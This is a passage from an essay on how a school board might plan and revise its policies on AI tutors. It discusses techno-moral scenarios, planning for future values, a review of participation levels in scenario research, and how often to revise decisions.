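Future people's approval doesn't settle the matter either. The narrator of the obesity-pill story is delighted with his society, but the pill helped form the standards he judges it by. A present-day reader who finds him appalling is also using standards that older technologies helped form. Swierstra and colleagues insist on distinguishing between describing a moral change and evaluating it. A techno-moral scenario describes the change, and a team that wants to revise its values has to evaluate the change itself by comparing cases and principles.

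### Planning by other people's values

A child who starts school at five will leave in about thirteen years and may work for another fifty. It seems arrogant to plan her education entirely by the values of a board whose members will mostly be dead when she retires. If the board expects her generation to care less about working alone, perhaps it should plan for that.

However, an expectation about someone's future values is a projection, and probably a less reliable one than a projection about technology. The board would also be helping to make it true, because pupils who never have to write alone may grow into adults who see no point in it. The board could then take this as evidence that it had predicted well.

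When planning around values people are expected to hold in the future, it helps to ask whose lives those values concern. A town that expects many Muslim residents should set aside land for Muslim burials, even if nobody on the present council shares their faith, because the values concern the residents' own deaths. But if a school board expects most people in 2040 to accept AI tutors that report children's moods to future employers, that gives it no reason to buy such a tutor now. The children who would suffer can't yet agree to it, and other people's approval would not make up for that.

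When the board can't tell what pupils will want, it can try to leave them the choice. Pupils who learn to write alone and later don't care about it have lost some lesson time, but those who never learn and later wish they had will find it much harder to catch up as adults. This favours keeping the skill, but the same argument applies to almost every skill, and school hours are limited. The board still has to decide which skills would be hardest to recover, and which of these its pupils are most likely to miss.

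### Who takes part

A board of adults could get all of this wrong simply because no pupil was in the room. Barnett, Kieslich and colleagues (2025), in *Scenarios in Computing Research*, studied how often researchers involve other people when they use scenarios. They searched the digital library of the Association for Computing Machinery, a professional society for computer scientists, and kept 59 full papers from January 2015 to January 2025 that used scenarios to explore the future of a new technology. They sorted them by how much influence the participants had:

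| Level | What participants could do | Papers |
|---|---|---|
| Consult | Rank or comment on what the researchers had prepared | 21 |
| Include | Change the researchers' options or outcomes | 13 |
| Collaborate | Help create the scenarios, with less power than the researchers | 17 |
| Own | Design the work as at least equal partners and decide its outcome | 5 |
| None | Nothing, because the authors wrote and judged the scenarios alone | 3 |

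In 64% of the papers, people without professional training in the technology or its field helped to create or evaluate the scenarios, but participants had authority over the outcome in only five papers, or about 8%. In 19 of the 21 papers that only consulted participants, experts alone wrote the scenarios. Participants then judged a future that somebody else had chosen. A pupil, for example, might answer a questionnaire about tutors without being able to ask why the school needs them.

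Some projects in the papers gave participants more say. In one project on smart devices, social housing tenants could change the future the researchers proposed and then imagine it in their own homes. In another, members of the ovaHimba, an indigenous people of Namibia and Angola, walked through their communities together and discussed which technologies they would want there.

The review is limited as evidence because it covers only one library and its search terms would have missed scenarios that go by other names. Barnett and colleagues also recorded how people took part but did not measure whether their participation improved the results. They say projects meant to empower marginalised groups tended to give participants more influence, but they found no salient patterns when they compared the papers' aims with the levels of participation.

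Arnaldi notes that analysts have generally written techno-moral scenarios themselves and only afterwards asked other people to react to them. He proposes workshops in which members of the public help write them. The European project TechEthos, in *Highlighting key ethical issues determined from scenario creation*, had separate stages for experts and citizens.

Pupils and parents may know little about how fast AI will improve, so the board can leave the projections to specialists, as long as the specialists don't also choose the values. Teachers can best judge which objectives a school could reach, and pupils and parents should have a strong voice in what those objectives are for. Choosing which outcomes to project also involves deciding what is worth looking at, so the board should let parents and pupils add questions before the specialists start work. In the third entry of the log, the board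 learned about the unfairness only because some parents complained, and asking them earlier might have avoided a year of delay.

### How often to revise

If the board reconsidered everything after each new model, teachers could not plan a term and pupils would not know which examination to prepare for. Even improvements can come too often. Suppose a new kind of examination requires ten extra hours of practice from each pupil at the start, then saves an hour a week. Pupils need ten weeks to make up that time, so if the board introduces another new kind every eight weeks, they never save time overall.

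The board can revise the three inputs on different timetables. It can revise a projection whenever a signpost appears, since this may not affect any recommendation. It can review its objectives before each school year. It should reopen a question about values when its principles can't handle a case, and allow more time and more people for that discussion. Pupils who have begun a two-year course should normally finish it under the rules they started with.

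A fixed timetable could leave pupils with a harmful tutor for months, so the board needs an exception for emergencies. It can agree in advance to switch off a tutor by the next morning if the tutor gives children dangerous advice, and it can do this without rewriting its aims. Collingridge advised making policies easy to correct, which doesn't require correcting them every month.

Some measures should change as little as possible because the board uses them to judge everything else. If it redesigned the unaided test every year, it could not tell whether a fall from 62 to 57 came from the tutors or from harder questions. Instead, it could keep a core of comparable questions for ten years and add new ones around it. The board could then change its mind about the tutors and still have a steady measure of what pupils can do without them.
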